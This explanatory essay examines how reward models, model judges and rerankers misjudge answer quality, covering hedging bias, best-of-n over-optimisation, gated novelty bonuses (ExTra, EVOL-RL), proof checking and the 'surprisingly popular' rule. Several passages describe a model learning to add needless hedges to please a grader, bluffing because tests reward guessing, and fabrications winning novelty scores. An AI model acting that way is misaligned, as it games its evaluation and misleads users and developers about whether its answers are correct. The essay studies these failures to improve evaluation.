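| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 46% | 5% |
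| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 28% | 5% |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 points | 40% | 34% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, but it chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one less than half the time. Its preference for unhedged answers depended little on whether it could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 98.6% when it couldn't.

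The test used one stock phrase and short answers. A hedge that explained what was uncertain, and why, might cost an answer less.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the models. They averaged the hidden states for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each answer's hidden state before the model scored the answer. The accuracy loss fell to less than 2 points for every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

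The same method failed on another bias, a preference for agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. This bias works against insight because non-obvious answers often contradict the user's assumptions. If someone asked which fridge shelf is best for bread, a grader with this bias might mark down an answer that recommended the freezer.

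Correcting a bias during training can also reverse it. The oldest of the five models preferred long answers. Developers had trained the newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference, and some of them preferred short answers even when those answers were wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem 81.2% of the time, but only 56.2% of the time after a language model had rewritten the correct solutions at nearly three times the length.

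### Where the dislike of hedging came from

Two studies from 2024 looked for the source of graders' preference for confident answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had a reward model score the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. The same DeBERTa model later lost the least accuracy to hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but its choices there were close to random, so it had little accuracy to lose.

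The data behind such models showed a milder version of the same pattern. When people compared two texts, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. They also chose plain text slightly more often than emphatic text.

When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. A rater who can't check an answer can therefore reasonably treat hedging as a bad sign. But when a reranker or a training program selects for confident wording, that wording becomes a weaker sign of correctness.

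In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even for answers that people had rejected. The two copies made the same claims, so at least part of the preference for confidence isn't due to differences in quality.

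Prompted judges had the same weakness. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), GPT-4o was given a reference answer and judged whether other answers were correct. It accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were plain, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo, an older model, showed no drop on the same answers. Nine people did a similar task, and hedging barely changed their accuracy (87.3% without it and 87.0% with it). People who produce preference data usually have no reference answer, which may be why hedging influenced them more.

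Readers respond to confidence too. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues ran a trivia game in which participants could rely on an AI's reply or look up the answer later. Participants relied on both emphatic and plain replies nearly 90% of the time, but when a reply was hedged, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on emphatic answers in every language it tested. A reranker that removes hedged candidates therefore also removes the cue readers use to decide when to check.

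### Other features that can pass for insight

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 biases in model graders, several of which could affect a reranker for insight. Assertiveness bias is a preference for confident wording. Concreteness bias is a preference for numbers and technical terms, as in the false claim that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite a source, even an invented one. Superficial reflection bias is a preference for the later of two answers when words like "wait, let me think about it" come between them.

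The test for each bias used 500 pairs of answers, altered to introduce that bias. A strong model discarded any pair in which the change had affected which answer was better. Each grader was tested only on pairs it had judged correctly before the change, so that an inability to judge the answers wouldn't be mistaken for bias. Both prompted judges and reward models showed substantial biases, though which ones varied from model to model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models.

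The made-up answer about bread and a cut apple is confident and concrete, so the first two biases would raise its score. Model graders' preference for narrow, technical research questions may have a similar cause.

Graders can also agree that an answer is insightful without agreeing that it is right. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues asked 21 model judges which of two answers was better, and separately which had more of each of 87 qualities. In one case about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

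When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average. But they agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, compared with 50% for random answers. If one answer is more accurate, at least one of two judges who disagree about accuracy must be wrong. The wording of the question also matters, since the judges agreed 89.2% of the time on which answer had more hallucinations, which sounds like nearly the same question as which was more factually accurate.

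Judges also gave these qualities different weights. Gemma-3-27B's overall choices depended more on empathy than on correctness. Cao and colleagues used labelled examples to reweight each judge's answers about the 87 qualities, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. A developer could give correctness more weight in the same way, but this wouldn't make a judge better at recognising which answer is correct.

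### How selection magnifies a bias

A simple mathematical model, which is only illustrative, shows how best-of-n behaves with a biased grader. Suppose each candidate's score is its correctness plus its appeal. Correctness is a matter of degree, such as the share of an answer's claims that are true. Appeal is everything else that raises the score, such as confidence, technical detail or novelty. Both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for correctness and σ for appeal, and the correlation between them is ρ.

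The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Only part of the winning candidate's lead comes from correctness, so its expected correctness, in standard deviations above an average candidate, is:

1.77 × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

The term after 1.77 is the correlation between the score and correctness. The 1.77 becomes 1.03 for four candidates and 2.34 for 64.

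| Spread of appeal (σ) | Correlation with correctness (ρ) | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect grader) | none | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.05 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.44 |

Appeal unrelated to correctness reduces the benefit of selection but never makes the result worse than a random pick. It also makes the winner look better than it is. With σ at 2 and ρ at 0, the best of 16 answers scores 3.95 points above average, but only 0.79 of those points, a fifth, come from correctness.

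Selection does harm when appealing answers tend to be less correct and appeal varies a lot. For each extra point of correctness, appeal changes by ρσ points on average. If ρσ is −1, the two cancel out, and the reranker's choice is on average no more correct than a random one. In the fourth row, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is no more correct than average, although its appeal is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If ρσ is below −1, less correct answers score higher on average, and drawing more candidates makes the chosen answer less correct.

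Nobody has measured σ and ρ for an insight reranker, but a developer who adds a novelty score to a correctness score sets σ by choosing how much weight to give novelty. Schapiro and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between surprise and usefulness. As a rough guide, if novelty and correctness had the same correlation, selection would do harm once σ exceeded 1.56.

### When extra candidates help at first and then hurt

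In that model, extra candidates either always help or always hurt, but with real graders they can help at first and then hurt, an effect called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They selected answers with a small model and graded the winners with the large one. As the number of candidates grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose more slowly and could eventually fall.

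For best-of-n, they fitted the large model's score with a simple curve:

score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the small model's errors build up. The curve peaks when d equals α/(2β). For 16 candidates d is 1.35, and for 60,000 it is about 3.2. Over-optimisation was less severe when the small reward model had more parameters or more training data. One weakness of the design is that the experiment would have counted confident wording as quality if the large model favoured it.

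Rare fabrications can produce such a peak. Suppose a grader ranks 99% of candidates perfectly by correctness. The remaining 1% are fabrications that are 2 standard deviations less correct than average but impressive enough that the grader ranks them above everything else. The chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one fabrication | Expected correctness of the winner |
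|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.63 |

A developer who tested this grader on four candidates would find it nearly perfect. Insight rerankers are especially prone to this problem because good non-obvious answers are rare, so developers have reason to draw many candidates.

Correcting a single bias may not help much. Fein and colleagues had their five reward models choose among 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, before and after correcting the models' length bias. The correction almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

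### Second thoughts are not a reliable sign of insight

Language models that reason in writing sometimes stop, write something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and try another method. Some researchers have compared these moments to human flashes of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for them in more than a million attempts at mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o, which did the labelling, found a change of approach in 6.31% of attempts. In mathematics, attempts with a change of approach were much less accurate than those without one.

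| Model | Attempts with a change of approach | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Some of this gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems. For the smallest model, comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. On crosswords, the smallest model did better when it changed course (20.1% versus 9.6%), but that difference wasn't statistically significant after the same kind of adjustment. The models almost never solved the Rush Hour puzzles, so those results are weak evidence either way. All three models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may change course more effectively.

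A change of approach may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the smallest model to reconsider every answer, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Asking for a second attempt can help, but a grader that credits the word "wait" would often reward the weaker attempts.

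### A correctness probe that did no better than surface features

A grader can also seem to recognise correctness while relying on much simpler features. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to pick the correct answer from four attempts at a logic question. On the 39 test questions that had both correct and incorrect attempts, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as answer length and whether there was a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times.

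This happened because many of the attempts never gave a readable answer. In 26 of the 39 groups, avoiding the unreadable attempt guaranteed a correct choice. Kirin then collected new groups in which all four attempts gave an answer. On 32 such questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, while random choice would be right 20.7 times on average. The probe may be slightly better, but the test was too small to tell.

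Another of Kirin's probes read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, before any answer appeared. It scored a correct attempt above an incorrect attempt at the same question in 74% of 73 test pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, Kirin found that this success came mostly from pairs in which the wrong attempt reached its answer first. The probe was right in 76% of those and 52% of the rest. It had apparently learned to detect haste, which is a useful warning sign on these puzzles but could mislead a grader on questions where a quick answer is fine.

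Without the comparison to surface features, the probe's 34 out of 39 would have looked like strong evidence that it could recognise correct reasoning. An insight grader needs the same check. If length, technical vocabulary and the absence of hedges predict its choices equally well, its high scores are not evidence that it recognises insight.

### Caution can be gamed too

Rewarding caution instead can make expressions of doubt uninformative, because a model can learn to please the grader by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer. Overcorrecting a grader has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models preferred a label of high confidence on answers they could identify as correct. Removing a moderate amount of the models' bias towards high confidence improved this match for some models, but removing too much left almost no relationship between confidence and correctness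 in any of them.

Needless hedging also harms readers' decisions. In two versions of the trivia game, the AI's wording was misleading on 5 of the first 20 questions and reliable on the next 30. Participants whose AI had hedged correct answers made the right decision 66% of the time in the misleading rounds and 98% in the later, reliable ones. For those whose AI had been emphatic about wrong answers, the figures were 76% and 86%. Needless hedging did more harm at first, but the effects of overconfidence lasted longer. Each version had only 25 participants.

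*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests encourage bluffing because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even for a stranger's birthday, where a guess is right about once in 365 tries. A better approach is to penalize both guessing and silence.

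They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, usual marking | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
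|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both systems. A model that always gives this answer avoids every penalty but earns no points on questions it could have answered correctly. The threshold is the earlier L/(1 + L) for telling readers something new, with L = 3.

A bonus for novelty lowers the threshold for answering, even if only correct answers can earn it. Suppose a correct non-obvious answer earns 3 points instead of 1, and a wrong one still loses 3. Giving the answer then has a positive expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 3/(3 + 3), or 50%. To keep the threshold at 75%, the penalty would have to rise to 9 points.

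Announcing a penalty for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. The models were told the penalty, allowed to abstain, and asked to maximise their expected score. They hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty. As the penalty rose, their expected scores soon fell below the score for never answering.

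The penalty also requires knowing which answers are wrong. That is possible in testing or training, but a deployed reranker has to estimate p. Kirin's results suggest that hidden states can help. Of the 70% of answers that a probe scored highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when answers were selected using surface features alone. The probe read the reasoning up to the final-answer line.

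The probe that read only the first 48 tokens was less useful. Once all four attempts were complete, adding it to a set of simple features gave no measurable improvement. Those features included how many of the answers agreed, although agreement is a poor guide to insight.

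## Keeping novelty tied to correctness

A correctness gate gives credit for novelty only to answers that pass a test of correctness, so a fabrication that fails the test gets no credit for being original. The hard part is finding a test, which is easiest for mathematics problems with known answers. Researchers have used gates to train language models on such problems.

### ExTra

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, started from GRPO, a common training method that, like Scientific Judge's, gives each answer in a group a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then normalises the rewards, which turns each one into an "advantage":

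advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every answer is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO also narrows a model's range of methods on easy problems.

ExTra adds a bonus for correct answers that use an unusual method. An embedding model, a small network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares each answer with recent correct answers to the same problem and with the other correct answers in the group:

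bonus = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × (1 − similarity to the closest of those answers)

The first factor is the gate. ExTra multiplies the bonus by a weight γ, normally 1, and adds it to the advantage. The table shows an example for a group of four answers, using invented similarities.

| Answer | Result | Similarity to closest correct answer | Bonus | Advantage without bonus | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
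| A (usual algebra) | Correct | 0.95 | 0.05 | +1 | 1.05 |
| B (geometric argument) | Correct | 0.60 | 0.40 | +1 | 1.40 |
| C (usual algebra with a slip) | Wrong | 0.90 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |
| D (invented theorem) | Wrong | 0.20 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |

Without the gate, D would get a bonus of 0.80. With γ at 3, its advantage would then be 1.40, higher than A's 1.15, and training would favour the invented theorem over an ordinary correct solution.

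ExTra adds the bonus after normalising the rewards. If it added the bonus before, A's advantage would fall from 1.05 to 0.70 just because B was more original. The effect is worse when all four answers are correct. Suppose three have a bonus of 0.05 and the fourth has 0.10, perhaps because of a small difference in wording. Normalising afterwards would give the three an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth +1.73, so training would push the model away from three correct answers. ExTra's order leaves the advantages at 0.05 and 0.10. Hu and colleagues justify this order with algebra, but their experiments varied the size of the bonus and the measure of novelty, not the order.

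ExTra can also learn from problems on which every answer was wrong. It picks the partial solution in which the model was least uncertain, on average, about the next token, and has the model continue from there.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Correct with one answer | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|
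| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with restarts | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with gated novelty | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| ExTra (both) | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| ExTra with γ at 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The largest improvement was 20 points, or six problems out of 30, in the last column for the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. A second small model improved less, by 1.0 point with one answer and 2.6 points with 16.

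A gate that denies the bonus to wrong answers doesn't make it safe to set the bonus arbitrarily high. With γ at 5, the model did worse than with no bonus, even with the gate in place. In the worked example, B's advantage would be 3.00 and A's 1.25, so training would concentrate on unusual methods, which may be less reliable on other problems.

The results also depended on how novelty was measured. When the bonus was based on surprisal, which is how improbable an answer was under the model itself, 67.9% of problems had at least one correct answer in 16. The figure was 68.2% when the bonus counted new four-word sequences and 73.2% when it compared meanings. Surprisal was a poor measure of novelty for quotations as well.

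ExTra trains a model, but a reranker could use the same gate by discarding candidates that fail a correctness test and ranking the rest by novelty. The test would need to be very accurate. Suppose a pool contains three fabrications, each more novel than any correct candidate. If the test rejects each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least one passes 27% of the time, and the reranker then picks a fabrication. With a 99% rejection rate, this happens 3% of the time.

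### EVOL-RL

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key. In their method, EVOL-RL, the model answers each problem 64 times and the most common result counts as correct.

An earlier method, TTRL, also trains a model to give its own most common answer, which can remove the variety in its answers. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on the 2024 AIME problems, it solved 16.7% of them whether it had one attempt or 16.

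EVOL-RL tries to prevent this by scoring novelty separately among the answers that agree with the majority and among those that don't. An answer's raw novelty is lower the more its reasoning resembles the rest of its group, or any single other answer. The program then rescales the scores so that the least novel answer in each group gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. The rewards are:

- **Agrees with the majority:** 0.5 + 0.5 × novelty
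- **Disagrees:** −1 + 0.5 × novelty
- **No readable numerical result:** −1

Here is an invented group in which three answers give 19 and two give 31:

| Answer | Result | Raw novelty | Rescaled novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 19 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 19 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| R | 19 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 |
| S | 31 | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 |
| T | 31 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |

In EVOL-RL, a minority answer can't earn a higher reward than a majority answer, however novel it is. EVOL-RL then normalises these rewards after including novelty, the order Hu and colleagues advise against.

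The table below compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, which none of them had trained on. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer, followed by the percentage solved by at least one of 16 answers.

| Method | Trained on 2024 AIME | Trained on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
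| TTRL | 4.6 / 18.5 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 15.9 / 37.4 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 / 42.0 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

Novelty helped in both cases, but much of the improvement over TTRL came from two other changes. One encourages the model to keep its choice of next token varied, and the other lets the probability of rare, highly rewarded answers rise faster. Combining novelty with these two changes also helped when an answer key replaced the majority vote, raising the share of 2025 AIME problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts by 9.0 points over GRPO alone.

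### When the majority is wrong

If the true answer in the example is 31, EVOL-RL rewards all three wrong answers and penalises both right ones. Novelty only reduces the penalty. If only one answer differs from the majority, its penalty isn't reduced at all, because rescaling a group of one gives a novelty of 0 and therefore a reward of −1, the same as for an unreadable answer. This is a serious defect in a method for finding insight, since a non-obvious answer may appear only once.

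EVOL-RL keeps more correct answers available for a later vote. Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one other answer was right when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. By step 180, the EVOL-RL share was back to 50.9%, about where it had started. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the right answer will eventually win.

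ExTra and EVOL-RL both reward new ways of reaching a result that matches the answer key or the majority answer. To find a result that contradicts what people believe, a grader needs a test that doesn't depend on their opinion.

### A result that experts thought impossible

The school method of multiplication takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, because it multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. People believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old found one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. Later methods take about n log n steps. For numbers a billion binary digits long, that is roughly 30 billion steps instead of a billion billion.

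Most experts thought that n log n was the limit. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that beats it, one of 372 results that Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. Its running time grows as:

n × (log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵

Two weeks later, David Harvey, who had helped find the n log n algorithm, responded in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). He remarked that this result, unlike most of the other startling results in the release, was not even "supposed to be true."

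Like earlier algorithms, the new one splits the numbers into digits, applies a Fourier transform, multiplies the transformed values in pairs and reverses the transform. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains that the speedup comes from rearranging the Fourier transform into a huge batch of simpler operations called Walsh transforms, which a computer can do slightly faster together than separately. The method is useless for numbers of any practical size because its fixed overhead is so large. Harvey still considers it an enormous theoretical advance because it improves on the previous record by far more than any other advance since 2007.

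Suppose a reranker had to rank this result among several answers to "How fast can a computer multiply?" Experts would have voted against it, and a grader trained on their preferences would probably have rejected it too. A novelty score would have ranked it highly, but would have ranked a flawed argument for an even faster algorithm higher still. With a proof, however, a reader can check each step without first deciding whether the conclusion is plausible.

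In November, OpenAI overturned another common belief among experts. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, and the lowest possible ω had been an open question since the 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that it was 2. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can do better.

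Other results in the October release confirmed what experts expected. One proved that a computer with very little memory gains no extra power from random choices, which, according to Aaronson, nobody had seriously doubted. So a result is not more likely to be true because it contradicts the experts. A grader that followed expert opinion would have been right about many of OpenAI's results, but wrong about two of the most surprising.

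### What checking a proof involves

Two weeks after the release, Harvey thought the multiplication result was plausible but had not checked the proof in detail. Harvey wanted a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, and an expert to confirm that the Lean version stated the right theorem. Without that confirmation, the software could verify a proof of a different theorem.

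Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the Lean language, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code have since been removed from OpenAI's release because of a sign error. The post also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before readers rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had run them systematically. A related result, on the exact number of steps a Fourier transform needs, has been checked more thoroughly. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked its Lean proof.

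The website Big O Speedrun lists improvements to such algorithms and labels each one as claimed, human verified or Lean verified. Novelty is easy to measure here because a new bound can be compared directly with the old one. By October 12, people had raised ε for multiplication to about 0.0015 in a human-verified result and 0.0016 in one that was only claimed. Even the larger value would save only about half a per cent on billion-digit binary numbers, before counting fixed overhead.

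A correct proof can still give its readers little insight. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems OpenAI solved, told Aaronson that the proof was so badly written nobody could read it without AI help. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which ideas are new and credit the sources of the rest, and that OpenAI did neither properly. A reranker that returned the most novel proven answer might need another step to make it understandable.

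### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Most questions have no proof or answer key. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city. Suppose that 65 of 100 people say yes and predict, on average, that 90% of people will say yes. The other 35 know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 85%.

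| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 85% | −20 points |
| No | 35% | 15% | +20 points |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer, although it loses the vote. The rule doesn't always favour the minority. If 70% of people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina and the average prediction is that 64% will say so, the majority's answer wins.

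To see why the rule works, suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 65% do because it isn't. Nobody is sure which situation they are in, so a sensible prediction of the share saying yes lies between 65% and 95%. The average prediction is therefore above 65%, which makes "yes" less popular than expected. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be below 95%, and "yes" would be more popular than expected.

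This argument assumes that people answer honestly, agree on how common each answer would be in either situation, and draw sensible conclusions from what they know. It also requires enough people for the shares to be reliable, and some of them must have relevant evidence. With more than two possible answers, it requires stronger assumptions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

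The rule suits a reranker for insight because, when it overrules the majority, it picks an answer that people expected to be rare. For example, someone who knows how starch behaves would say that a fridge doesn't keep bread fresh, and would expect most people to say that it does.

Repeated samples from one language model fit the assumptions badly. They come from the same training, so they differ mainly by chance rather than because some have better evidence. If the model could predict its own answers perfectly, the actual and predicted shares would match, and the rule would have no difference to use in choosing an answer. Using several models, or giving each model different documents, would better approximate a crowd of people with different knowledge.

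On open-ended questions, the rule can also favor an invented answer because no other model predicts it. Suppose 20 models give advice about stale bread. Thirteen recommend the fridge, six the freezer, and one the fridge with a cut apple. If the average predictions are 73%, 27% and 0%, the fridge gets 8 points less than predicted, the freezer 3 points more and the apple 5 points more, so the rule picks the apple. A developer could require a minimum number of votes, but this would also exclude a correct answer that only one model had found.
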